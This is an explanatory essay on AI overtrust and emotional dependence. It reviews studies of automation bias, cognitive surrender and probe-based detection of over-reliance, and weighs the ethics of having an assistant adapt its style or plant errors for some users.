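# Should AI assistants change their persuasive and emotional style for users who trust them too much?

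## What overtrust is and what an assistant could change

AI assistants such as ChatGPT answer questions and give advice, and some people use them for company. Some users believe an assistant when it is wrong, and some come to depend on one emotionally in ways that harm them. One proposed remedy is for the assistant to change how it talks to these users, for example by being less warm or expressing more doubt.

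A tenant who wants to move out of her flat asks how much notice she owes the landlord. One assistant replies, "Great question, and don't worry, I've got you! You need to give thirty days' notice in writing. Send the letter today and you're all set." Another replies, "Give thirty days' notice in writing. That is the usual period, but I haven't seen your lease, and some leases require more." Both recommend thirty days, so if her lease requires sixty, both are wrong and the mistake may cost her a month's rent. But the first reply discourages her from checking the lease before she posts the letter, while the second gives her a reason to check. Changing the first reply into the second is a *style adjustment*, a change in warmth, confidence, hedging or pace that leaves the recommendation the same.

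### Trust and reliance

Much of the vocabulary comes from older work on autopilots and industrial controllers. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines *trust* as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They call it an "attitude" because they place trust after a person's beliefs about the machine and before the intention to use it. For a chatbot user, trust roughly means "I believe this will help me, though I can't be sure."

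Trust is *calibrated* when it matches how reliable the assistant is on the task at hand. *Overtrust* is more trust than that reliability warrants, and distrust is less. Reliability can vary by task. An assistant may be very good on the general rules of renting but useless on a lease it has never seen, so a tenant who trusts it equally on both will overtrust it on the lease, even if her trust is about right on average.

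*Over-reliance* is acting on an assistant's wrong advice. It is a behaviour, whereas overtrust is a belief, and Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) insist on this distinction in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. Trust makes people more likely to rely on an assistant, but it doesn't determine whether they will. The tenant may half doubt the answer and still post the letter because the removal van comes at noon.

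Accepting advice is over-reliance only when the advice is wrong. The table lists the four possible outcomes, using names from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a paper on how people use AI advice.

| | The user accepts the advice | The user rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Correct adherence | Detrimental override (under-reliance) |
| **The advice is wrong** | Detrimental adherence (over-reliance) | Corrective override |

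Suppose an assistant answers 90 questions out of 100 correctly. A user who accepts every answer over-relies ten times and gets 90 right answers. A user who rejects half the answers at random over-relies only about five times, but she also rejects about 45 right answers. Any warning that makes people accept less across the board will reduce over-reliance in this way, and it can still leave them worse off. That is why *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which is about testing how well people work with AI, recommends that test-makers measure both whether people catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone.

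However, the table records only what the user did, not what she believed beforehand. If the tenant already believed the period was thirty days, the assistant's wrong answer changed nothing, yet she still falls in the over-reliance cell. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes a stricter method that counts only cases where the user's first answer differs from the advice, and records whether she then moved from wrong to right, moved from right to wrong, or kept her answer. This requires knowing her first answer, so many experiments have people answer before they see the advice.

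A single case of over-reliance does not prove overtrust. If an assistant is right 99 times in 100 and checking an answer takes an hour, a sensible person will sometimes accept a wrong answer without having trusted the assistant too much. Showing overtrust requires comparing a person's pattern of reliance over many answers with how often the assistant is right.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without adequate checking. It can lead people to follow a wrong instruction, or to do nothing because no instruction came. Lee and See give an example of inaction. The navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

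Researchers explain the tendency either as a way of saving effort, with people accepting the machine's answer instead of checking, or as overtrust in the machine. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) uses this contrast to separate a weak form of the bias from a strong one. The tenant who leaves her lease in the drawer shows the weak form. If she takes it out, reads "sixty days" and still goes with the assistant's thirty, she shows the strong form. The two probably call for different help. A nudge to check the lease might be enough in the first case, but in the second she has already read it, and her idea of how much the assistant knows needs to change.

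### Believing errors and needing company

Everything so far assumes that somebody can find out the right answer. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that calibrated trust makes sense only for what decision theorists call small-world problems, where one can list the options and possible outcomes. The tenant's notice period is such a problem, but there is no established right answer against which to calibrate her trust when she asks whether to leave the flat and the partner she shares it with. Benk and Sokol would keep the idea of calibrated trust but stop people from using it as a general standard. That seems right, and it means that "overtrust" has a precise sense for facts and a much looser one for life advice.

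*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that wrong advice provides a fairly clear threshold, since reliance becomes over-reliance when the user accepts a wrong output. Emotional support lacks this threshold because it may not include a recommendation that could be right or wrong. To set a limit by quantity, someone would have to decide how much comfort from a machine is too much. The paper instead looks at the character of the reliance: whether it has become compulsive, whether it crowds out other sources of support, and whether the person has begun to hand over their own judgement. It also separates this pattern of behaviour from any harm that follows, because either can occur without the other.

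*Emotional dependence* is a narrower idea than theirs because it requires harm. It means relying on an assistant for comfort or company to a degree that harms the user's wellbeing or other relationships. Much intense use does not meet this definition. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with an assistant, lists behaviors that its coding scheme does not count as dependency, such as very long sessions on technical work, calling the assistant a friend, and talking through one's feelings at length while other support remains in place.

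A person can easily accept an assistant's wrong answers without being emotionally dependent on it, or the reverse. People might be more inclined to accept wrong answers if they have a low *need for cognition*, meaning that they don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Psychologists measure this trait by asking people how well a set of statements describes them, including one about avoiding situations that call for thinking in depth. The questionnaire on bonds with AI in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding (2026)* has quite different statements, such as "I am deeply emotionally dependent on interacting with the AI" and one about feeling sad and anxious at the thought of losing the connection. Lins de Holanda Coelho, Hanel and Wolf (2018), in *The Very Efficient Assessment of Need for Cognition*, describe need for cognition as unrelated to loneliness, shyness or sociability.

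A busy man who dislikes fine print might paste the assistant's answer into his letter and never think about the assistant again. His neighbour enjoys reading contracts and would have caught the sixty days, but since her divorce she has talked to the assistant every night and stopped returning her sister's calls. More hedging might help him but would do little for her. A gentle suggestion to ring her sister might help her more.

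One person can also have both problems. Ibrahim and colleagues raise the possibility that attachment to a model makes people rely on it more for ordinary tasks too, but they leave this to future research.

### What could change, and on what grounds

The most obvious thing an assistant could adjust is how much confidence it expresses, for example by saying "probably thirty days" instead of "thirty days". Ibrahim and colleagues note that people hear a bare statement as a confident one, so an assistant that doesn't say how sure it is in effect claims to be quite sure. But if it hedges because the user is gullible, and not because the answer is uncertain, the hedge misstates how reliable the answer is.

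A *counter-explanation* is a short statement of why the assistant's own answer might be wrong, such as "this would be wrong if your lease sets its own notice period". It is a little more than a change of style because it adds information, but it doesn't change the recommendation.

*Cognitive forcing* is an interface step that makes users think before they accept advice. The tenant might have to type her own guess before the answer appears, or wait a few seconds for it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) suggests asking the user, "Why might this AI recommendation be wrong?" The user then has to come up with the counter-explanation that the assistant would otherwise give.

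The remaining adjustments have more to do with companionship than with facts. A developer can reduce an assistant's warmth, such as the "don't worry, I've got you" in the first reply, and remove first-person talk of feelings, such as "I missed you". The developer can also have the assistant suggest that the user consult a person, which helps with both problems because that person might be a housing adviser or a friend. Pauses also help with both, and OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) mentions reminders to take a break during long sessions. Warmth may also affect trust in an assistant's facts, since Ibrahim and colleagues warn that empathetic language can lead people to think a system is more competent than it is.

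An assistant that makes these changes only for some users needs a way to identify them. The most direct way is a questionnaire. The short form of the need-for-cognition scale has only six statements, but users have to fill it in, and it measures a stable trait, so it can't show how carefully someone is thinking at a given moment. Behaviour can give evidence of this. A system could record how often a user accepts its answers, how quickly, and whether they ever open a source. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) works on this shorter timescale and adapts the help to the user's current trust, with a supporting explanation when trust is low. A third source is the content of messages, which is best suited to detecting emotional dependence. Users who write that they like talking to an AI more than to real people have given a fairly clear sign of it. Age is the crudest indicator, whether the user states it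 or the system estimates it.

Much of this is *profiling*, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict a person's traits, condition or behaviour. *What is automated individual decision-making and profiling?*, from the British data protection regulator (the ICO), quotes the definition in UK data protection law, which names health, personal preferences, reliability and behaviour among the things a profile may cover. Under that definition, a system that scores people on how easily it misleads them is almost certainly profiling them.

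Any such system will also produce *false flags*, users whom it wrongly classifies as vulnerable or overtrusting. OpenAI compares this to medical testing, where even a very accurate test for a rare condition can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose one user in 10,000 has the problem, and the test is right 99 per cent of the time both for people who have it and for people who don't. Among a million users, it will flag 99 of the 100 who have the problem and 9,999 who don't. The proportion of false flags is much lower when the problem is more common, so it depends on what the system is looking for.

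### Three designs

The simplest design protects everyone in the same way. Every tenant gets the sentence about the lease, and no assistant tells a user that it missed them. This design needs no profile of the user, but careful users have to read warnings they don't need.

Another option is to let users choose their own settings. The tenant might choose a blunt, cool style for legal questions and keep a warm one for everything else. This leaves the decision with her, but it works only if people who trust too much know that they do.

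The last kind of protection depends on what the system infers about the user. The assistant speaks as usual until a user's behaviour or messages suggest a problem, and then changes its style. This spares most users the friction but requires monitoring all of them. Products can combine the three kinds, for instance by setting a default for everyone that adults can switch off.

Two of these designs act on people who have not asked for it, which raises the question of paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry analyses paternalism as interference with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, for their own good. The person need not know about the interference, so a silent change of tone could qualify, though it is debatable whether such a change interferes with autonomy.

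*Soft paternalism* allows interference with a choice only on the grounds that the choice may not be informed or voluntary. In John Stuart Mill's standard example, a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge, and no one can warn him in a language he understands. A soft paternalist will hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and will let him cross if he does. By the same reasoning, an assistant may interrupt the tenant to say that her lease could differ. If she understands that and still wants the cheerful answer without the caveat, a soft paternalist has to let her have it. A compulsory pause that she can never switch off therefore needs a different justification.

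## Who follows a wrong AI answer: the cognitive surrender experiments

A design that protects only some users needs a way to tell who accepts an assistant's mistakes. Psychologists asked a similar question long before chatbots existed, and *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, traces this research on automation bias to aviation and healthcare. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises more of the research, including a 2012 review of medical decision aids by Goddard and colleagues, and reports that people are especially likely to skip checking when they have a lot else on their minds.

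*Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024) reviews older studies of personality, in which extraverts tended to trust machines more, while neurotic people and people confident in their own abilities trusted them less. In Chung and Yang's experiment, 130 people watched for threats in drone photographs using a detector that was right 62 to 70 per cent of the time. Over the 100 rounds, some participants adjusted their trust sensibly, some had trust that swung wildly, and some hardly trusted the detector at all. Seven personal characteristics predicted which type a person was with 70 per cent accuracy. But Chung and Yang picked those seven out of 28 because they differed between the types in the same 130 people, so the prediction would probably be less accurate for other people.

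Unlike a threat detector, which gives an alarm or an all-clear, a chatbot gives a fluent explanation on almost any subject, and the user decides whether to ask for one. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied this situation in three experiments with 1,372 participants. They preregistered the experiments, fixing their hypotheses before they had the data. They were looking for what they call *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny.

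### Seven puzzles and a rigged assistant

Shaw and Nave's participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. Gizmodo's *‘Cognitive Surrender’ Is a New and Useful Term* gives a classic example: if five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? The answer is five minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, but many people first think of 100 minutes.

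Study 1 took place in a university laboratory. Of the 359 participants, 121 worked alone and 238 had ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) next to each puzzle and could choose whether to use it. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation. It behaved normally on any other subject.

Participants with the assistant opened the chat on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right answers 93 per cent of the time and wrong answers 80 per cent of the time. Participants working alone solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with the assistant solved 71.0 per cent when its answer was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong, a gain of 25 points and a loss of 14 (the abstract gives the loss as 15). Both averages for the group with the assistant include puzzles on which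 the participant never opened the chat.

The 80 per cent figure overstates the assistant's influence. The assistant's wrong answer was always the intuitive one, so some of the people counted as following it would have written 100 minutes anyway. Identifying them would require the stricter method that Raees and Papangelis describe, in which participants commit to an answer before they see the advice. The drop of 14 points is a better measure of the harm.

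Someone who was going to be wrong anyway also loses nothing by taking bad advice. Overall, people with the assistant solved about 51 per cent of the puzzles, five points more than people working alone, even though it was wrong about half the time. So using it was not foolish on balance, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best policy. Shaw told the psychology news site PsyPost, in Dolan's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (2026), that the experiments are a clean demonstration but not a full account of how people use AI elsewhere.

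The participants' higher confidence is harder to justify. Those with the assistant rated their confidence at 77 per cent on average, against 65 per cent for those working alone. Their confidence did not fall significantly as they received more wrong answers. In Study 3, which asked about confidence after every puzzle, people were about equally confident whether the assistant had been right or wrong.

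*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a larger effect in the same direction. In one of its experiments, access to AI advice lowered participants' accuracy by about 18 points but raised their confidence by 46 points, or by about 36 when they had something at stake. Their willingness to suspend judgement also fell by about 16 points. Users who feel unsure may go and check the lease, but they have less reason to if the assistant has removed their doubt.

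### Time pressure, money and feedback

Study 2 tested whether time pressure makes things worse. All 485 participants could use the assistant on every puzzle but one, and about half had only 30 seconds per puzzle. On the unaided puzzle, the time limit cut accuracy from 47 to 33 per cent. When the assistant was available, accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 52 to 39 per cent. Some of the drop came from people running out of time, which Shaw and Nave counted as a wrong answer.

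The share of wrong advice that people followed barely changed, at 75 per cent without a time limit and 72 per cent with one. But in the pooled data from all three studies, people who asked for help and got a wrong answer rejected it and solved the puzzle themselves about 20 per cent of the time, and only 6 per cent under time pressure. When the assistant was right, people who regularly used it under time pressure solved 71 per cent of the puzzles, far more than people without the assistant solved with no time limit.

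Study 3 had 450 participants. Half of them got 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that participants solved in Studies 1 and 3.

| | Working alone | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Study 1** | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| **Study 3, no money or feedback** | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
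| **Study 3, money and feedback** | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

With financial incentives and feedback, people rejected 42 per cent of the wrong AI answers they asked for, up from 20 per cent, and followed 92 per cent of the right ones, up from 88 per cent. Their trust became better calibrated, which a warning that makes people equally wary of all advice cannot achieve.

But these participants also did much better alone, so it isn't obvious that they became less vulnerable to the assistant. Wrong advice left them 19 points below their unaided score, compared with 12 points in the other group. This comparison is rough because each person had only one unaided puzzle. The bonus and the feedback seem to have made people think harder in general, but much of the harm from wrong advice remained.

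Study 3 can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied feedback separately. Their participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability and then discussed five of them with an assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some people and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth conversation of one experiment, it tried to talk everyone out of a correct answer they had been confident about.

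When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right succeeded 67 per cent of the time, and one that had always been wrong succeeded 21 per cent of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. People who never found out that the assistant had misled them four times were no warier of it the fifth time. The condition without feedback is closer to ordinary use than Study 3 is, since a tenant may not learn that her notice period was wrong until the landlord writes back.

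### Traits that predict following

After the puzzles, Shaw and Nave's participants filled in short questionnaires on trust in AI and need for cognition, and took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The table below gives the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds double for a person who scores one standard deviation higher on the trait, and a ratio below 1 means they fall. (About two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average.)

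| | Solving the puzzle despite wrong advice (Study 1) | Following wrong advice after asking for it (Study 1) | Gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice (all studies) | Following wrong advice instead of correcting it (all studies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust in AI** | 0.36 | 3.47 | 2.81 | 4.36 |
| **Need for cognition** | 1.86 | 0.74 (not significant) | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| **Fluid intelligence** | 1.96 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.37 |

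Trust has the largest effect in most of these comparisons. If someone of average trust would follow 80 in 100 wrong answers, the Study 1 estimate implies that a similar person one standard deviation more trusting would follow about 93, and one a standard deviation less trusting about 53. More trusting people also opened the chat more often, which exposed them to more of its errors. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) warns organisations about this combination, in which the keenest users of AI are the least likely to question it.

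However, participants rated their trust after they had used the assistant. Someone who has just accepted five of its answers may report more trust because of that, so the ratios probably overstate how well trust predicts who will follow a wrong answer. A system that used trust as an early warning would have to measure it before the mistakes happened.

Need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys thinking, has a weaker and less consistent effect. In Study 1, people high in need for cognition opened the chat less often and did better on the puzzles where the assistant was wrong, but once they had asked it, they were not reliably less likely to follow a wrong answer. In Study 2, neither need for cognition nor fluid intelligence predicted whether people followed the advice they had asked for. People high in need for cognition were clearly more likely to correct the assistant only in the pooled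 data.

Jones and colleagues also measured need for cognition, as part of a questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion. People one standard deviation higher on the trait were persuaded 3.9 percentage points less often. So if an average person gives in 70 per cent of the time, someone fairly high on the trait still gives in about 66 per cent of the time, and someone fairly low about 74 per cent.

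Confidence in the particular answer mattered more. Jones and colleagues estimate that, among participants who started with the right answer, the assistant would persuade 82 per cent of those who were 50 per cent confident to abandon it, and 60 per cent of those who were 90 per cent confident. The same person can be harder to mislead about physics than about probability, which a personality score can't capture.

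*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) found that personality mattered even less. In two experiments, with 159 and 316 participants, people played doctors and used a set of rules to choose medicines for sick aliens. Most had help from an AI that recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a correct but inferior one 20 per cent of the time and a wrong one 20 per cent of the time. Some saw its recommendation straight away, others had to give their own answer first, and a third group got a random mixture, with no recommendation on some cases. The study defined over-reliance as giving the same answer as the AI when that answer was wrong or inferior.

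The second experiment tested whether over-reliance was related to need for cognition, the "Big Five" personality traits or people's own view of how well they work under pressure. No trait significantly predicted over-reliance. The paper describes a few correlations as marginal, including -0.31 for need for cognition and -0.28 for neuroticism, both among people who were not under time pressure.

Even these results are uncertain, because a correlation of 0.31 in a group of about 136 people would be highly significant, but the paper reports a p-value of 0.10. The numbers may be some other kind of coefficient. If the p-value is right, the true correlation is nearer 0.14. The direction of the neuroticism result still matches Chung and Yang's finding that distrustful participants tended to be high in neuroticism.

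Ibrahim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in which people low in need for cognition over-relied on AI more. Swaroop and colleagues suggest two reasons for the disagreement. Their game-like puzzles may have drawn in people who don't usually enjoy thinking, and they measured each trait with only a few questions. A third possibility is that most of their participants got the AI's recommendation without asking for it. In Shaw and Nave's first study, people high in need for cognition protected themselves partly by not opening the chat, which most of Swaroop's participants could not do.

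All these traits relate to mistakes about facts. Emotional dependence has its own predictors, and these experiments give no evidence that a dislike of puzzles is one of them.

### Age, expertise and knowledge of AI

*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) gives little support for using age as a substitute for a personality test, even though products often know a user's age. Its 56 younger and 74 older participants did not differ significantly in their trust in AI, although 84 per cent of the younger group had used a language model and only 12 per cent of the older group had. This comparison measured trust rather than over-reliance, and samples this small could miss a modest difference. But a rule that treated older people as more trusting would need better evidence than this.

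Expertise matters more, though even very experienced people often follow wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build its credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 per cent to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among the very experienced.

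*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports smaller effects in radiography. Wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points among all participants and by 9.6 points among students. Correct feedback raised it by about 13 points for both groups. If this pattern is general, beginners who were made to ignore the AI would lose as much as anyone else by missing its good advice, so they need help spotting its errors instead. Expertise also varies by subject, so an assistant that answers questions about leases, mammograms and pensions would have to judge the same user's expertise separately for each.

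More general knowledge of how chatbots fail seems to help. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer that was wrong half the time. Participants could look things up elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Those who knew more about chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong.

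Whether people checked the AI's answer depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. Some checked every answer because they wrongly believed the questions were too hard for a chatbot, and others never checked. Consulting a second AI was associated with higher accuracy, but ordinary web search was not.

### From averages to individuals

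A trait can differ reliably between two groups and still be a poor guide to which group a person belongs to. In Study 2, Shaw and Nave compared participants who opened the chat at least twice with those who opened it once or never. The regular users scored lower on need for cognition, 3.36 against 3.57, and the reported probability that chance alone would produce such a gap is less than one in a billion. But the test seems to count each puzzle as a separate observation, since it uses more than 2,000 observations from 485 people. That makes the result look much more certain than it is and makes it easy to overlook how small the gap is.

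By the printed figures, non-users average about a fifth of a standard deviation higher than regular users in need for cognition. In a randomly chosen pair of one regular user and one non-user, the non-user would have the higher need for cognition about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Trust in AI distinguishes the groups better, with the regular user scoring higher about 65% of the time. Both comparisons are only about who opens the chat, which is easier to observe directly.

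Suppose an assistant tries to find the 250 heaviest over-reliers among 1,000 users by flagging the 250 with the worst scores on some trait. Suppose also that the trait has a correlation of 0.3 with over-reliance, roughly what Swaroop and colleagues reported for need for cognition, and that both follow a bell curve. The assistant will catch about 95 of the 250 heaviest over-reliers. That is 38 per cent of the people it flags, compared with 25 per cent if it had flagged people at random. The other 155 flagged users are false positives, and another 155 heavy over-reliers go unflagged.

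With a correlation of 0.14, which fits the printed p-value better, the share falls to about 31 per cent. Longer, more careful questionnaires would raise these figures somewhat, because measurement noise weakens correlations, but few people will fill one in before asking an AI assistant a question.

Past behaviour predicts over-reliance better. Swaroop and colleagues split their participants into a half that over-relied more and a half that over-relied less, and in both experiments most people stayed in the same half as the session went on. The paper reports this as test statistics, which work out to about seven in ten people staying in the same half, compared with five in ten by chance. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 to 0.6 between over-reliance in the first part of the session and in the second. With a correlation of that size, if an assistant flagged the quarter of users who over-relied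 most early on, about half of them would also be in the top quarter later.

Even this may be optimistic. All the behaviour came from one session with one kind of puzzle, and everyone outside the mixed-assistance group had the same form of assistance throughout. Since some forms produced more over-reliance than others, part of the consistency may come from the interface rather than the person. In the first experiment, when people began with an untimed shift, their over-reliance in that shift also did not predict what they did in the next three, some of which were timed. Measuring over-reliance also requires knowing when the AI's answer is wrong. The experimenters knew this, but an assistant in ordinary use generally lacks this information. One way around this is to include some questions with known answers.

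Swaroop and colleagues also looked at whether the two halves would benefit from different help. Among people under time pressure who received a mix of assistance types, the heavier over-reliers scored 55 per cent on hard cases when the recommendation came first and 70 per cent when they had to answer before seeing it. The others did about equally well either way and were faster when the recommendation came first. The analysis was exploratory and used existing data, so nobody in the experiment received help chosen to suit them.

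## Detecting people who over-rely and changing the help they get: the Harvard experiments

Some of the same researchers then ran the missing experiment in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025). They sorted participants by how readily they followed wrong advice, then gave the two groups different help. The help differed only in whether and when the recommendation appeared, so the study tests treating users differently, but not changing the assistant's style.

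Participants again spent a 20-minute shift treating sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and its own set of rules. Under one rule, two symptoms together might point to a third condition, and under another, that condition might call for a certain medicine. The best medicine treated the most symptoms. The help varied from puzzle to puzzle, as it had for one group in the earlier study. The AI's recommendation came with the puzzle, after the participant's own answer, or not at all.

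### Two planted errors

A *probe question* is one whose answer the experimenters already know. They deliberately show a wrong recommendation on it to see whether the user accepts it. In the first experiment, with 147 people, every fourth puzzle in the first ten minutes was a probe, starting with the third. Easy probes were better than hard ones at identifying people who over-rely, probably because even careful people rely on the AI when a puzzle is hard.

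The best probes were easy puzzles that participants answered before seeing the AI's recommendation. Two of these were enough to classify people as over-reliers or not with 92 per cent accuracy. Adding response times, general reliance on the AI or personality scores did not improve the accuracy.

The researchers again split participants in half, so guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time. This also means that half of any group count as over-reliers, however careful they all are. A developer would more likely want to find a smaller group, such as the most over-reliant tenth of users. If a test were 92 per cent accurate both for them and for everyone else, it would flag 164 of every 1,000 users, 72 of them wrongly.

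The 92 per cent figure is also uncertain. Each participant saw only one of four kinds of probe, so the figure for the best kind seems to be based on about 37 people. With a sample that small, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 97 per cent. According to the paper's introduction, the probes predict over-reliance on later questions, but in the methods section they are compared with over-reliance across the whole first half of the session. If that half included the probes, responses to them were part of the outcome they were supposed to predict.

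Personality was again only weakly related to over-reliance. Over-reliers scored lower on need for cognition in the first experiment, but the difference was not significant in the second, which had 526 people. A questionnaire on willingness to consider other opinions separated the groups more clearly, though only the second experiment used it.

### Different help for each half

Swaroop and colleagues based their rules for helping each group on data from their earlier study. For each situation, they picked the form of help that had led to the most accurate answers. If two forms tied on accuracy, they picked the one that had led to quicker answers.

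Over-reliers saw the recommendation straight away when the AI was certain and saw none when it was uncertain. The others saw the recommendation straight away unless the puzzle was easy and the AI was certain, in which case they had to answer first.

Unlike any real assistant, the simulated AI counted as uncertain exactly when its recommendation was wrong. The rule for over-reliers therefore hid every wrong answer from them, though not the inferior ones.

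In the second experiment, participants took about six minutes to answer two probes and then got one of four kinds of help. The table compares their accuracy with the AI's, in percentage points, and gives their average time per puzzle.

| Help after the probes | Over-reliers: accuracy | Over-reliers: seconds | Others: accuracy | Others: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rules for their own group** | +3 | 32.5 | +5 | 50.6 |
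| **Rules for the other group** | −3 | 37.5 | +8 | 39.8 |
| **Recommendation always first** | −3 | 31.0 | +9 | 43.5 |
| **Random mixture** | −10 | 39.1 | +9 | 48.6 |

Over-reliers did significantly better with the rules tailored to them than with any of the alternatives. For the other participants, the differences in accuracy could be due to chance, but the rules tailored to them made them slower than the over-reliers' rules did, and slower than always seeing the recommendation first. Across all participants, personalised help did not significantly improve accuracy.

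The second row of the table suggests a simpler policy: give everyone the over-reliers' rules. With those rules, the more careful people were at least as accurate as with their own, took about 11 seconds less per puzzle and found the AI more helpful. Judging by these figures, the policy would have produced an average accuracy about 6 points above the AI's at 36 seconds per puzzle, compared with 4 points and 42 seconds for personalised help. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, and in the first experiment the careful group did about equally well under either set of rules. But a single policy would avoid having to probe and classify users. Most of the benefit seems to have come from hiding wrong answers, which a developer would want to do for everybody.

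Personalised help may also have made some careful people less careful. Among people the probes had classed as not over-relying, those who got personalised help later accepted 41 per cent of wrong recommendations, while those who got the random mixture accepted 18 per cent. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that six minutes was too short for people to learn to check the AI, so their habits depended on the help that came next. An assistant that classifies someone early and then changes its help may therefore change that person's habits, making the classification out of date.

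### Planting false answers outside the laboratory

Participants didn't know which puzzles were probes, and no real patient depended on their answers. To use the same method, a deployed assistant would have to deliberately make errors when answering questions that matter to people.

In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) argue that workplaces should plant mistakes in AI output to detect staff who over-rely on it. They compare these *reliance drills* to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff. In their main example, doctors use an AI to draft replies to patients, and about one draft in a thousand contains a planted medical error. A doctor who tries to send one of these drafts is told of the mistake at once. The email system blocks outgoing messages during the drill, and doctors can suspend drills when a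 reply is urgent.

Even with these safeguards, Hunter and colleagues warn that staff may become anxious about being tricked, stop trusting good advice, or switch to outside AI tools that nobody monitors. They want employers to debrief people after each drill and to check for harm. For some work, such as the command of nuclear weapons, they allow drills only in a separate training environment.

A public chatbot lacks the most important of these safeguards, because its developer can't stop a user from acting on a wrong answer the way the hospital can stop an email. If a probe wrongly tells a tenant that she owes her landlord fourteen days' notice, she may close the chat and post the letter before any correction appears. And because the best probes are easy questions, the developer would usually have to make the assistant give a wrong answer where it would otherwise have given a correct one.

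Using probes less often would reduce the harm they do but also make them less useful. If one answer in a thousand contained a planted error, a user would need about 2,000 answers on average to see two. Swaroop and colleagues could classify people in six minutes only because a quarter of the early puzzles were probes.

Consent would remove some of the deception. A user could agree in advance that a few answers will be deliberately wrong, but she could still act on one, and knowing about them may make her more careful, which would spoil the measurement. People who accept things without checking may also be the most likely to click "agree" without reading.

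Debriefing could help users learn from the test. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people grew wary of a misleading assistant only when they found out it had been wrong. But users have to see the correction before they act, and even then they may overreact by rejecting good advice.

An assistant could test for over-reliance with invented material, so that users don't act on false answers about their own affairs. For example, a user could choose to take a short exercise about an invented lease, knowing that some of the assistant's answers would be wrong, and see her results at the end. The results may not reflect her usual behavior, since someone who reads an invented lease closely during a test may not read her own that closely late at night. Still, this seems the only defensible way for a public assistant to run such a test, because secretly giving people false answers about their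 own affairs puts them at risk.

Ordinary behaviour might reveal over-reliance without probes. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, 2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who used a chatbot for a quiz, an article summary and a travel plan. Participants with lower over-reliance read the task carefully at the start and edited text after pasting it. Those with higher over-reliance skipped the initial reading, copied whole sections and kept going back to the chatbot's answers. Some of them hesitated and asked follow-up questions but still accepted the chatbot's false information, so a follow-up question is not a reliable sign of caution.

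But the researchers had planted errors in the chatbot's answers to find out who over-relied. Such a detector would need similar testing before anyone used it on other tasks. They also used a browser extension that recorded what people did on the task page and in the chat. A chatbot on its own can't detect whether the tenant has opened her lease, and software that tracked this would be far more intrusive. The participants came from two universities and were 22 years old on average, so other users may behave differently.

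### Learning when to withhold an answer

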